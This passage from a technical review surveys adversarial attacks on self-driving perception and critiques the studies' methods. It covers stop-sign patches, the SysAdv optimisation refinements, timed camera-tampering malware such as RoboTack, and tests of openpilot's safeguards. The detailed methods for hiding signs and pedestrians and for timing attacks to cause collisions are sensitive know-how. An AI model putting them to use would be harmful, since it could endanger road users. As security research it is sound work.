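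An attack that makes the detector produce many false boxes can also damage tracking without any hijack. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked two detectors on images from CARLA and passed the boxes to four trackers that use Kalman filters. They measured HOTA, a score that combines how well a tracker finds objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56 per cent to 15–17 per cent. The attack changes the image data directly, so the attacker needs access to the camera's output. With a single pattern for all frames, most false boxes were labelled as birds or chairs, which a driving system that mainly tracks vehicles would often discard.

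The H and R arithmetic also does not fit every tracker. Some newer trackers carry a learned memory of each object from frame to frame, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks this memory. Simulated blur and noise, optimised for the attack, cut the trackers' score for linking objects across frames by 8 to 9 points.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

Braking distance and track deletion cover only two steps between sensor and brakes. In their survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe the whole route with a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are physical attacks (such as a patch or a laser), errors inside the software, and physical consequences (such as hard braking or a collision). Each arrow has a condition that must hold for an error to pass from one node to the next.

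The conditions refer to attributes of the errors, most of which take three values:

- *Precision* is how exactly the attacker controls the error.
- *Continuity* is low if the error lasts a single frame, medium if it affects several frames but not reliably, and high if it occurs in every frame.
- *Distance* is how far the error appears from the victim vehicle. A close error calls for an immediate response, a medium one will matter soon, and a far one has no direct influence.

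Other attributes record how large the error is and whether it changes over time. Rules determine how the values change as the error passes through the system. Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high because it bridges gaps. Prediction can turn a medium distance into a close one because it extends an object's path into the future. Hard braking or a collision requires a close error.

The main example is the phantom lead vehicle described earlier. The direct path through the graph, from false detection to braking, is hard to complete because it requires a phantom at close range. The longer path runs through tracking and prediction, which turn a medium distance into a close one. For this path, the attacker must sustain the phantom over many frames and make it move, and the false object must remain after fusion with the camera data.

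An example shows why the longer path works. Suppose the phantom is 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph, 3 metres to the side of its path, and seems to pull out from the kerb at 1.5 metres per second. The predictor places it in the middle of the path two seconds later, just as the car would arrive. To stop 5 metres short of the phantom, the car must brake hard, at 4.9 metres per second squared, even though the phantom was still 30 metres away when the planner reacted.

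Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude from such graphs that continuity is a common bottleneck. Filters correct brief faults, so attacks that remove objects or mislead the predictor must persist. An earlier attack on trajectory prediction was much harder to sustain over six frames than to carry out in one. The errors that matter most are also often the hardest to produce, because nearby objects return many LiDAR points and fill many camera pixels, which makes them difficult to fake or hide. Attacking through tracking and prediction avoids that problem but requires more precision and continuity.

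The graph's categories are coarse compared with the arithmetic, because a single threshold cannot fit trackers with different values of R. An attack must succeed in at least 90 per cent of frames to have high continuity, which the graphs for hiding objects from cameras require. Yet with R = 6 and independent frames, a miss rate of 80 per cent would delete a track after 0.7 seconds on average. With R = 40, even a miss rate of 90 per cent would seldom be enough.

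The graph is more useful for finding paths that nobody has tried. Apollo and Autoware track objects by type, so an object whose label keeps changing can lose its track even though the detector finds it in every frame. A count of missed objects would not include this error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this on recorded data by switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker dropped the original track, and the new one was too short for the predictor to use.

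### Margins that absorb errors and steps that magnify them

A planner keeps a margin around every object, so a small perception error may not change the car's path or speed. Suppose a car would pass a parked vehicle with 1.1 metres to spare, and its planner requires 0.5 metres. If the detector places the vehicle 40 centimetres too close to the lane, the plan stays the same. If the error is 70 centimetres, the gap seems too narrow, and the car stops or swerves. On a tighter street, where the real gap is 0.55 metres, an error of 10 centimetres has the same effect.

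Real systems absorb errors in other ways too. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its motion and may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. One published attack relies on small errors around a parked car growing into a large prediction error, but they argue that Apollo would not predict the parked car's motion at all.

When prediction does run, it magnifies an error because it multiplies a false velocity by the length of the forecast. If a box drifts sideways by 10 centimetres per frame at 20 frames per second, it seems to move at 2 metres per second. After three frames the box is only 30 centimetres out of place, but a three-second forecast at that velocity is wrong by 6 metres. The Kalman filter reduces the effect because it accepts only part of each shift.

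Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, built an attack based on this principle. A fixed pattern on a vehicle's body shifts the vehicle's detected position a little more in each of three frames as the viewing angle changes. From this growing shift, the tracker and predictor wrongly infer that the vehicle is cutting in. On recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the planner responded with hard braking in up to 87.5 per cent of cases.

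That rate depends on the choice of scenes. Ju and colleagues chose scenes where the vehicle was close to the car's future path and the viewing angle changed enough for the pattern to work. Most encounters on an ordinary drive would probably not meet both conditions.

The graphs don't include probabilities, so they show which paths an error can take but not how often it completes them. An attack that must pass four steps, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of success, reaches the brakes in 24 per cent of attempts, but its graph looks the same as that of an attack that never fails. Zhang, Luo and colleagues asked 15 specialists to judge the graphs, mostly for papers the specialists had written or knew well. On each measure of accuracy, at least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty.

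## Replaying measured detection errors in a simulator

A simulator can put a patched stop sign in front of a virtual car, but its images only approximate what a real camera records, so a patch may work better or worse in simulation than on a street. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often a detector missed printed signs outdoors and then imposing the same miss rates on a simulated car. Theirs is the central study of this design. Its widely known result, though narrower than it sounds, is that attacks that hid stop signs from a detector did not make the car run them.

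### From printed sign to simulated car

The team chose three published attacks that cover part of a stop sign with a printed pattern: RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations, 2018), SIB (*Seeing Isn't Believing*, 2019) and FTE (*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). They paired RP2 with YOLOv2, SIB and FTE with YOLOv3, FTE with YOLOv5, and SIB with Faster R-CNN, a slower and usually more accurate detector. Nobody had published code for the attacks, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and used sign images from SIB's inventors. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0 per cent of frames over the last 30 feet, close to the 63.5 per cent in the original paper.

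They printed each sign at full size, stood it beside a real road and filmed it with an iPhone 12 Pro Max from the position of an approaching car. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane does not do. Distances ranged from 45 metres, the braking distance at a little over 50 mph, down to 4 metres, where the stop line drops out of the camera's view. The team split this stretch into nine bands, eight about 5 metres long and the last 1 metre long, and filmed each separately. They then ran the detectors on the videos and computed a detection rate for each band from at least 400 frames.

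The car drove in the LGSVL simulator, on a map of San Francisco at noon in sunshine. In every frame the simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the test software randomly kept or deleted this detection, based on the detection rate measured at the car's current distance from the sign. For SIB on YOLOv3, for example, the measured rate between 20 and 25 metres was 38.2 per cent, so the software deleted the sign in about 62 per cent of frames at that distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a lane-following planner from Apollo, a PID speed controller of the kind openpilot used, and a separate steering controller.

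The car's motion affects detection only through its distance from the sign. If the car brakes, it spends more frames in each distance band, so the detector has more chances to find the sign, but the simulator's images don't affect whether it does.

### No violations from the original attacks

The team did ten runs from varying start positions for each combination of attack, detector and speed, at 25, 30 and 35 mph. They counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line. None of the five pairs of attack and detector caused a violation, although the attack success rate averaged about 45 per cent. The same group had reported an early version of this finding in a 2022 poster, where RP2 and FTE had no effect on the whole vehicle at common speeds.

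The result follows from the distances at which the patch worked. At 30 mph the car needs at least 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected the sign carrying the SIB patch in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker already had the sign when the car had to brake. The patch worked well only farther out, where the car could detect the sign late and still stop in time.

The 45 per cent figure also overstates the effect of the attacks. Each pair's success rate is the average of the miss rates in the nine distance bands, including the far bands where the detector also misses ordinary signs. Scored the same way, signs without patches have a "success rate" of 66 per cent with YOLOv2, 44 per cent with YOLOv3, 26 per cent with YOLOv5 and zero with Faster R-CNN. The patches added only 5 to 15 percentage points. Much of the apparent gap between detector and vehicle comes from this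 way of counting, and less comes from later modules compensating for errors.

The Faster R-CNN pair was hardly a test. The detector found the patched sign in every frame up to 40 metres away, and the team suspects that the SIB images they received were made for a different trained version of the detector.

The zero does not apply to every speed. At 35 mph the car needs 20 metres to stop, and YOLOv2 never detected even a clean sign from farther away than that, so a car relying on it would cross the line even without an attack. The team's later results leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because in those combinations the car did not always stop for a clean sign.

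### SysAdv

Attackers usually optimise a patch by pasting it onto signs of many sizes against many backgrounds and adjusting its pixels until the detector misses the sign on average. Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which changes the mix of sizes in that average and can be added to any of the earlier attacks.

Its first change is to how often each sign size occurs. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres is therefore 60 wide at 20 metres, 120 at 10 and 240 at 5. A car at steady speed covers 20 metres while the sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels, but only 5 metres while it grows from 120 to 240. Between 40 and 5 metres, the sign is thus 30 to 60 pixels wide in 57 per cent of the frames and 120 to 240 wide in 14 per cent. Earlier attacks drew sizes evenly from 30 to 240 pixels,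 so 14 per cent of their samples were in the smaller range and 57 per cent in the larger.

The general rule follows from the same relation. If the car starts at distance D₀, drives at speed v and records η frames per second, then by the time the sign is s pixels wide the camera has taken

F = (D₀ − fL/s) × η/v

frames. Differentiating with respect to s gives ηfL/(vs²), so the number of frames at each size falls with the square of the size. SysAdv draws sizes with probability proportional to 1/s². Thirty simulated approaches at 25 mph produced a distribution of the same shape.

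The second change is to optimise the patch only for the sizes the sign has within the system-critical range. A patch optimised for every size tends to fail at those sizes. A simulation-only test with RP2 and YOLOv2 compared a patch optimised for widths from 30 to 416 pixels with one optimised for 30 to 100 pixels. The first hid the sign in 98.6 per cent of frames at 4 to 5 metres but in at most 1 per cent between 10 and 20 metres. The second hid it in 68.3 per cent between 10 and 15 metres and in 81.1 per cent between 15 and 20 metres.

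With both changes, the effect of the printed FTE patch moved closer to the car. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv5 missed the sign.

| Distance to sign | Clean sign | Original FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

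Running the new rates through the simulator produced violations in every combination that the team kept. They also tested each change alone.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | 1/s² only | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
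| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average violation rate over these six rows is 20 per cent with the size rule alone, 28 per cent with the critical range alone and about 70 per cent with both. The miss rates for YOLOv5 at 30 mph show why the two work better together. Between 15 and 20 metres, either change alone left the miss rate below 2 per cent, but both together raised it to 47 per cent.

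At 25 mph, the patch caused no violations at first, because the car can stop within about 10 metres and the patch hid almost nothing between 10 and 15 metres. The team then added a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother, and got one violation in ten runs (10 per cent). That single violation does not show that the attack works at 25 mph.

The improvement is smaller in one respect than the table suggests, because any crossing of the line counts as a violation. With the redesigned patch, YOLOv5 still found the sign in 96 per cent of frames between 10 and 15 metres. A car at 35 mph that brakes at full force from 15 metres before the line stops about 5 metres past it. That can be dangerous at a junction, but it is different from driving through at full speed, and the violation rate counts both the same way.

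### Gentler braking

The zero results for the original attacks also depend on how hard the car brakes. The team varied the braking and the tracker's settings for the FTE patch on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. The three pairs of H and R come from Apollo, Autoware.AI and the research tracker, in that order.

| Tracker (H, R) | Braking | Original FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 100% |
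| 4, 6 | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| 3, 5 | 3.4 m/s² | 50% | 100% |
| 3, 5 | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 90% |
| 4, 40 | 3.4 m/s² | 40% | 100% |
| 4, 40 | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

The original attack caused violations in 11 of 30 runs when the car braked at the rate the paper calls safe. The results of zero violations apply to a car that brakes as hard as it can, and few passengers would accept that at every stop sign. The paper reports in its abstract and conclusion that earlier attacks had no effect on the vehicle, without mentioning the braking condition.

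The patch may not have caused all 11 of those violations. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car has to start braking 36 metres before the line. YOLOv5 detected a clean sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres and in about half between 30 and 35 metres, so a car that never brakes harder would probably overrun the line at some clean signs too. The table has no row for a clean sign under gentle braking, so the number of violations caused by the patch is unknown.

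The last two rows concern the tracker. The redesigned attack succeeded in every run, even against a tracker that keeps an object through 40 misses. The paper mostly describes the attack as making the tracker lose the sign, but the detector rarely found the sign beyond 20 metres, so there was usually no track to lose, whatever the value of R.

### Pedestrians

Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with an adversarial T-shirt, a published pattern that hides its wearer from person detectors. They inserted the pattern digitally into real videos, marking where its four corners should go, rather than filming someone in a printed shirt. The simulated car then approached a pedestrian at the same three speeds, with ten runs per combination.

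| Detector | Speed | Original shirt | Shirt with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 20% | 50% |
| YOLOv2 | 30 mph | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv2 | 35 mph | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 50% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 50% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 35 mph | 80% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 10% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 60% | 90% |

The original shirt, an unchanged attack from the existing literature, led to a collision in 47 per cent of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82 per cent. The original did make the simulated car hit someone in seven of nine combinations. The paper's general statement about earlier attacks is based only on stop signs.

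The shirt had more effect than the sign patches at the distances that matter. With YOLOv5, it hid the pedestrian in 37 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, whereas the original FTE patch hid the sign in 0.3 per cent. Again there is no baseline collision rate, here for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. The missing baseline matters most for YOLOv2, which was poor at detecting even clean stop signs at a distance. The 100 per cent collision rate at 30 and 35 mph could include collisions that would have happened without the shirt.

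### Limits of the replay

The replay draws each frame's result at random, independently of the others, but real misses cluster. At 30 mph, the redesigned FTE patch has a 47 per cent miss rate between 15 and 20 metres. The car crosses that band in about seven frames, assuming 20 per second. With independent draws, the chance of getting the four detections in a row needed for a track is 19 per cent, so the car should fail to stop in time in about 81 per cent of runs. If instead the glare on a given day determined whether the detector found the sign throughout the band or not at all, the miss rate would be the same, but the car would get its track in 53 per cent of approaches and cross the line in only 47 per cent.

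The calculated 81 per cent is very close to the simulator's 80 per cent. For this kind of attack, the simulator adds little to the arithmetic of the previous section, because the car drives at constant speed until it has a track and the result depends on whether the track comes in time. But the same calculation predicts that a car using YOLOv2 would overrun a clean sign at 25 mph in about four runs out of ten, and the paper reports no overruns. Perhaps the tracker did not require strictly consecutive detections, or the software ran at a higher frame rate than the calculation assumes.

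The 400 frames per band come from a short video of one sign on one road on a sunny day, so they are closer to one observation than to 400. Rain, dusk or a dirty lens could change every rate in the table, and the simulator would still replay the rates measured from that video. Using a single San Francisco map matters less here than in a test with rendered images, because the scenery never reaches the detector. Filming on more days would have tested the attack better than adding maps, which would mostly have varied the road's shape.

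With only ten runs per cell, a change from 0 to 100 per cent is still clear, but the differences between 20, 40 and 50 per cent in the braking table could all be due to chance.

The replay also reproduces only missed detections, since it either deletes a sign or leaves it in its exact true place. A real detector misplaces boxes and misclassifies signs too, and either error could delay a track or start a false one.

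The paper appeared in 2023 but tested older detectors, including YOLOv2 from 2016 and YOLOv3 from 2018. The attack barely affected Faster R-CNN, the detector that was best at finding distant signs. The attacker also had full knowledge of each detector, which an outsider would not have of the detector in a commercial car.

The simulations had no second source of information to check the camera against. A LiDAR would probably have registered the pedestrian whatever the shirt looked like, and the team suggests such a cross-check. A car with stop signs marked on its map would not depend on seeing them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that some production cars also keep a sign in memory until they have passed it.

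### Stop-sign tests that do not use the replay

Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the attack would work on a real automated car. The 2022 poster announced tests on a chassis the size of a real vehicle, but the 2023 paper contains only simulator runs. Other closed-loop studies of stop signs give some idea of how much the results depend on the design.

Shen and colleagues, from the same group, had put the patched signs into the simulator's own images and run the detector on them. They drove at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. RP2 and SIB never caused a violation, and the third attack, ShapeShifter, succeeded only at 10 mph. The outcome resembles that of the replay, but the mechanism was the opposite. In the rendered images the patches worked at close range, after the tracker had picked up the sign, and the tracker kept the sign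 through the missed detections. ShapeShifter succeeded at 10 mph because a slow car spends more frames near the sign, enough for the tracker to drop it.

The closest thing to an independent replication is *AdROD*, which tests a defence mainly against SysAdv. The team, mostly at a different university, printed a SysAdv patch and filmed it from a vehicle. The patch did not affect an undefended YOLO detector between 20 and 12 metres, but the detector missed the sign in 78 per cent of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Wang and colleagues filmed the reverse pattern.

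The two sets of rates would produce different simulated drives. With the *AdROD* rates, a car at 25 mph would see the sign well before it has to brake, in the last 10 metres, and would run the sign only if the tracker dropped it during the approach. *AdROD* attributes these rates to the camera, which could not resolve the pattern beyond 12 metres. A replayed result therefore applies only to one combination of patch, print, camera and detector, and a different camera can turn a certain violation into a normal stop.

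*AdROD* also ran a closed-loop test, using the driving software OpenCDA in CARLA, with rendered images in place of measured rates. The car began to stop after three detections within a short window, at least two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, it missed more stops as the speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than half its stops when the patch's brightness was adjusted most of the way to the surroundings, and more than 10 per cent when the brightness matched them completely. These results support the claim that SysAdv can affect a whole vehicle, but they do not confirm the violation rates in the 2023 paper, because the detector, the stopping rule and the source of the errors all differ.

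The results of such tests depend heavily on the stopping rule. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a CARLA car at 85 km/h applied constant braking once its detector found a stop sign with enough confidence. It stopped for a clean sign and drove past an attacked one. The car had no planner, which might have reduced the attack's effect. It was also driving very fast for a road with a stop sign. Full braking from 85 km/h takes over 46 metres, so the detector has to find the sign from much farther away than in the other studies.

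*RACF* (2026) used a physical car platform whose controller accumulates detections before it brakes. Software overlaid a patch on the sign in the camera image for 0.5 to 3 seconds. When the patch covered 30 or 60 per cent of the sign, the detector's confidence fell, but it still detected the sign occasionally, often enough to trigger braking every time.

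## Injecting perception errors into driver assistance with emergency braking and a human driver

Wang and colleagues replayed measured miss rates. In fault injection, researchers instead choose an error, such as making the car ahead seem 15 metres farther away than it is, and write it directly into the software. The experiment shows how the rest of the stack responds to an error of that size, but not how often an attacker could cause it.

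Researchers have also used the method to test automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a human driver, two safeguards that the stop-sign studies left out. Both can help a car recover from an attack.

### Why the moment matters

Fault injection comes from reliability engineering, where engineers corrupt a value in a computer to test whether the system still works. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) used it to study accidental faults in two driving stacks, Apollo 3.0 and NVIDIA's proprietary DriveAV. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazard, meaning that the car never came within 1 metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or strayed 0.8 metres from the lane centre. The next sensor reading soon replaces a single wrong value, filters and controllers smooth out what remains, and in most frames nothing is close enough to hit.

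To find the exceptions, the team considered 41 types of single error in each of the 2,400 frames of a simulated drive. Trying every combination for one drive would have taken 615 days. They instead trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the stack depend on one another. For each frame and error, it predicts the car's motion a moment later, from which the team calculated a safety margin:

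safety potential = distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path − distance the car needs for a comfortable stop

An error is critical if it turns a positive safety potential into zero or less. Over three drives with Apollo, the method found 561 critical errors in under four hours, and 460 of them (82 per cent) led to a hazard in the simulator. Those 460 fell in only 68 of 7,200 frames, for example when the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake for one. The 82 per cent applies only to errors chosen for being dangerous, which make up 0.2 per cent of all possible combinations.

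*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents RoboTack, an attack that exploits this concentration of danger. The malware sits between the camera and Apollo 5.0 and changes pixels so that a pedestrian or vehicle seems to vanish, leave the car's lane or enter it. A small neural network predicts how far the safety potential would fall if the attack ran for a given number of frames, and the malware attacks only when the predicted fall is large enough. The malware keeps each shift within the detector's ordinary noise, so Apollo's Kalman filter accepts it.

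Apollo drove in the LGSVL simulator with two cameras and a LiDAR. As a control, the team ran the same attacks with random start times and durations.

| False perception | Median frames attacked | Accidents, chosen moment | Accidents, random moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead vanishes | 48 | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Car ahead leaves the lane | 65 | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| Crossing pedestrian vanishes | 14 | 82.6% | 10.4% |
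| Crossing pedestrian leaves the lane | 32 | 84.1% | 3.5% |

When the malware chose the moment to attack, 299 of 568 runs (52.6 per cent) ended in an accident, compared with 29 of 568 (5.1 per cent) when the timing was random. When the timing, the object and the type of error were all chosen at random, none of 131 runs ended in an accident. Pedestrians were easier to attack than vehicles because Apollo's LiDAR detector did not register them until they were fairly close, while it recognised vehicles from farther away. The attack that made a pedestrian vanish lasted 14 frames, which is less than a second at 15 frames per second.

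Unnecessary braking depended less on timing. With a parked car that seemed to enter the lane, Apollo made an emergency stop in 94.6 per cent of runs when the attack's timing was chosen and in 50 per cent when it was random.

The team counted an accident whenever the safety potential fell below 4 metres, because the simulator halted runs when the car came within 4 metres of an object. For example, a car at 45 km/h that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 26 metres ahead, its safety potential is 3 metres, so the run counts as an accident even though the car can still stop in time. Some of the accidents may therefore have been near misses. The comparison between chosen and random moments is more reliable, because the same definition applies to both.

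A filter that tolerates small errors is vulnerable when those errors all point the same way. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) simulates an attacker shifting a car's speed reading by a small, sustained amount. A Kalman filter alone did not prevent a collision with the car ahead.

### Adding a driver and an emergency brake

Neither of Jha's studies included a human driver. Openpilot relies on its driver to catch mistakes, so an attack on it must cause a crash before the driver reacts.

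Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, timed attacks on openpilot with simple rules instead of a trained network. One rule triggers false acceleration when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and would cover the gap in less than 2 to 3 seconds. They corrupted the steering, throttle and brake commands, and 83.4 per cent of attacks caused a hazard, nearly always without warning to the driver.

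Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, used the same kind of rule to attack perception. Malware altered the pixels showing the rear of the car ahead, which made openpilot overestimate the distance to it. In CARLA, a car at 60 mph approached a slower one from 75 metres behind. Without safeguards, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.5 per cent when the same kind of alteration was made at random times.

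The team then added a simulated driver, openpilot's limits on acceleration, and AEB. The attack still succeeded in 82.6 per cent of runs, both when AEB was switched off and when it received the altered images. When AEB had its own unaltered camera, the rate fell to 48.7 per cent. It braked in every run, but often too late, because the gap had shrunk gradually.

They also tried the attack on a real Lexus running openpilot. Two small robots pulled a mock car ahead of it, made of plastic pipe with a photograph of a car's rear attached. Without the attack, the Lexus slowed and followed at about 5 mph. With it, the Lexus hit the mock car even though AEB was switched on, and the warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact. This confirms that such a distance error can defeat a real car's safeguards. However, the malware changed the images inside the device, so the test does not show that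 a printed patch would have the same effect.

### Openpilot in six highway scenarios

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, made the most systematic comparison of these safeguards. They connected openpilot 0.9.7 to the MetaDrive simulator, where the car cruised at 50 mph and caught up with a slower vehicle that started 60 or 230 metres ahead. In four of the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead drove at a steady 30 mph, sped up from 30 to 40 mph, slowed from 40 to 30 mph, or braked suddenly to a stop. In the other two, a car cut in from the next lane, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead changed lanes.

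The team injected three kinds of error:

- *Distance:* they altered openpilot's estimate of the gap to the vehicle ahead by 10 metres when the true gap was under 80 metres, by 15 metres when it was under 25, and by 38 metres when it was under 20.
- *Curvature:* they changed the curve that openpilot wanted to steer by 3 per cent while the car crossed a marked area of road, which turned the steering by up to 10 degrees.
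- *Mixed:* they injected both errors.

Each set of safeguards required 360 runs, 120 for each kind of error, with ten runs for each combination of scenario, starting distance and kind of error.

AEB compares the time to collision with three thresholds that depend on the car's speed v in metres per second. The last two columns apply them to a car travelling at 50 mph, with the gaps calculated for a vehicle ahead travelling at 30 mph.

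| Braking force | Time to collision below | At 50 mph | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | v/3.8 | 5.9 s | 53 m |
| 95% | v/5.8 | 3.9 s | 34 m |
| 100% | v/9.8 | 2.3 s | 20 m |

Production systems generally brake much later than the simulated AEB, because drivers would not tolerate near-full braking 53 metres behind a moving car. The simulated AEB therefore probably prevents more crashes than a typical real one.

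The simulated driver brakes hard 2.5 seconds after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration, a gap shorter than a car's length, excessive speed, or another car cutting in. If the car comes within half a metre of a lane line or triggers a lane departure warning, the driver steers back to the centre, also after 2.5 seconds. At 50 mph the car covers 56 metres in that time. Another safety check blocks commands outside openpilot's limits of 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking. If the safeguards conflict, automatic emergency braking overrides the driver.

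The table shows the share of attacked runs in which the safeguards prevented an accident. An accident here is a collision with the vehicle ahead or one alongside, or a departure from the lane.

| Safeguards | Distance error | Curvature error | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| AEB with corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| AEB with independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
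| Driver and safety check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, check, AEB with corrupted data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, check, AEB with independent sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

### How large the injected distance error was

The size of the injected error largely explains why every unprotected run with a distance error ended in an accident. In normal driving, openpilot settled 24 to 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If its estimate of the gap is 38 metres too large, the estimate stays above that following distance until the bumpers touch, so openpilot keeps closing in. Once the gap had shrunk to about 2 metres, openpilot stopped detecting the vehicle and accelerated into it.

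Chen and colleagues took their injected distance errors from the camera attack by Zhou and colleagues, but the average errors in that study are smaller. On recorded highway video, the attack added 18.7 metres on average when the vehicle ahead was less than 20 metres away, about half of the 38 metres that Chen and colleagues injected. With a constant error of 18.7 metres, openpilot 0.9.7 would by this arithmetic settle 5 to 11 metres behind the vehicle ahead, which is dangerously close at 30 mph but not a crash. Errors of 10 to 14 metres did cause crashes in the earlier study, which used an older version of openpilot that followed more closely. Chen and colleagues tested only one set of distance errors, so their results do not show how large an error has to be to cause a crash.

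The same arithmetic explains the difference between the two kinds of AEB. Suppose the car approaches a vehicle at 30 mph with a closing speed of 2 metres per second. AEB with an independent sensor brakes at a gap of about 8 metres. With 38 metres added to the gap in the corrupted data, the time to collision never appears to fall below 19 seconds, so AEB that uses this data doesn't brake. In the experiment, AEB with corrupted data braked in only 23 of 120 runs.

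An independent sensor does not guarantee safety. It prevented every accident here but only about half of those in the earlier study, where the car was faster and the error came from an attack that adapted to the situation.

### Steering errors and conflicting safeguards

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road ahead and does not steer, so it prevented only about 40 per cent of accidents from curvature errors. It succeeded when it happened to stop the car for the vehicle ahead before the car left its lane. The driver did not do much better, because a car can leave its lane in less than the 2.5 seconds the driver needs to react. With a reaction time of 1 second, the driver alone prevented 77.5 per cent of these accidents, and with 3.5 seconds, 40 per cent. On a road with a quarter of the normal friction, roughly that of ice, the driver, safety check and AEB with corrupted data together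 prevented 18 per cent, down from 47 per cent with normal friction.

The curvature results also give a rough idea of how much of the variation in the table is due to chance. The curvature attack does not change the distance estimate, so both kinds of AEB should perform equally. They nearly did on their own (40.0 and 40.8 per cent), but they differed by six points when combined with the driver and the safety check (47.3 and 53.3 per cent). Smaller differences elsewhere in the table therefore mean little.

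In the mixed attacks, the driver alone prevented 69.2 per cent of accidents, but the rate was only 50.0 to 51.7 per cent with the safety check and an AEB that could override the driver. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between AEB and the driver, since an AEB that takes control to brake also stops the driver from steering. This is plausible, but their results don't demonstrate it. The driver and the safety check without AEB prevented just 38.3 per cent, so adding the check lowered the rate and adding AEB raised it again. They did not test the driver with AEB but without the check, which would have shown whether AEB lowers the rate by itself.

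The team also tried a neural network that took over when openpilot's commands differed too much from its own. Although it received clean sensor data, it prevented only 23 to 40 per cent of accidents. In runs with injected distance errors, it avoided nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead but left the lane 66 per cent of the time.

### Crashes without an attack

Openpilot also crashed without an attack. Chen and colleagues ran each of the six scenarios 20 times without injected errors or safeguards. Three scenarios produced no accidents and two produced one each, but openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. The attack raised the accident rate in that scenario from 50 to 100 per cent. Over all six scenarios, it raised the rate from 10 per cent (12 of 120 runs) to 100 per cent.

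The ten crashes may be little more than one observation. Ten of the 20 runs started from each of two distances, and openpilot failed particularly when the vehicle ahead braked on a curve. If the braking happened on a curve from only one starting distance, the simulator may have repeated nearly the same crash ten times.

The study reports no second baseline of runs with safeguards but without an attack. Some of the accidents that AEB prevented would probably have happened under openpilot even without an attack. In four of the six scenarios, the unattacked car came within half a metre of a lane line, close enough for the simulated driver to take the wheel. Some of the driver's interventions in the attacked runs may therefore have been unrelated to the attack.

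The distance results may also not hold for the current openpilot, which uses the position of the car ahead only as a fallback.

### Injection studies since then

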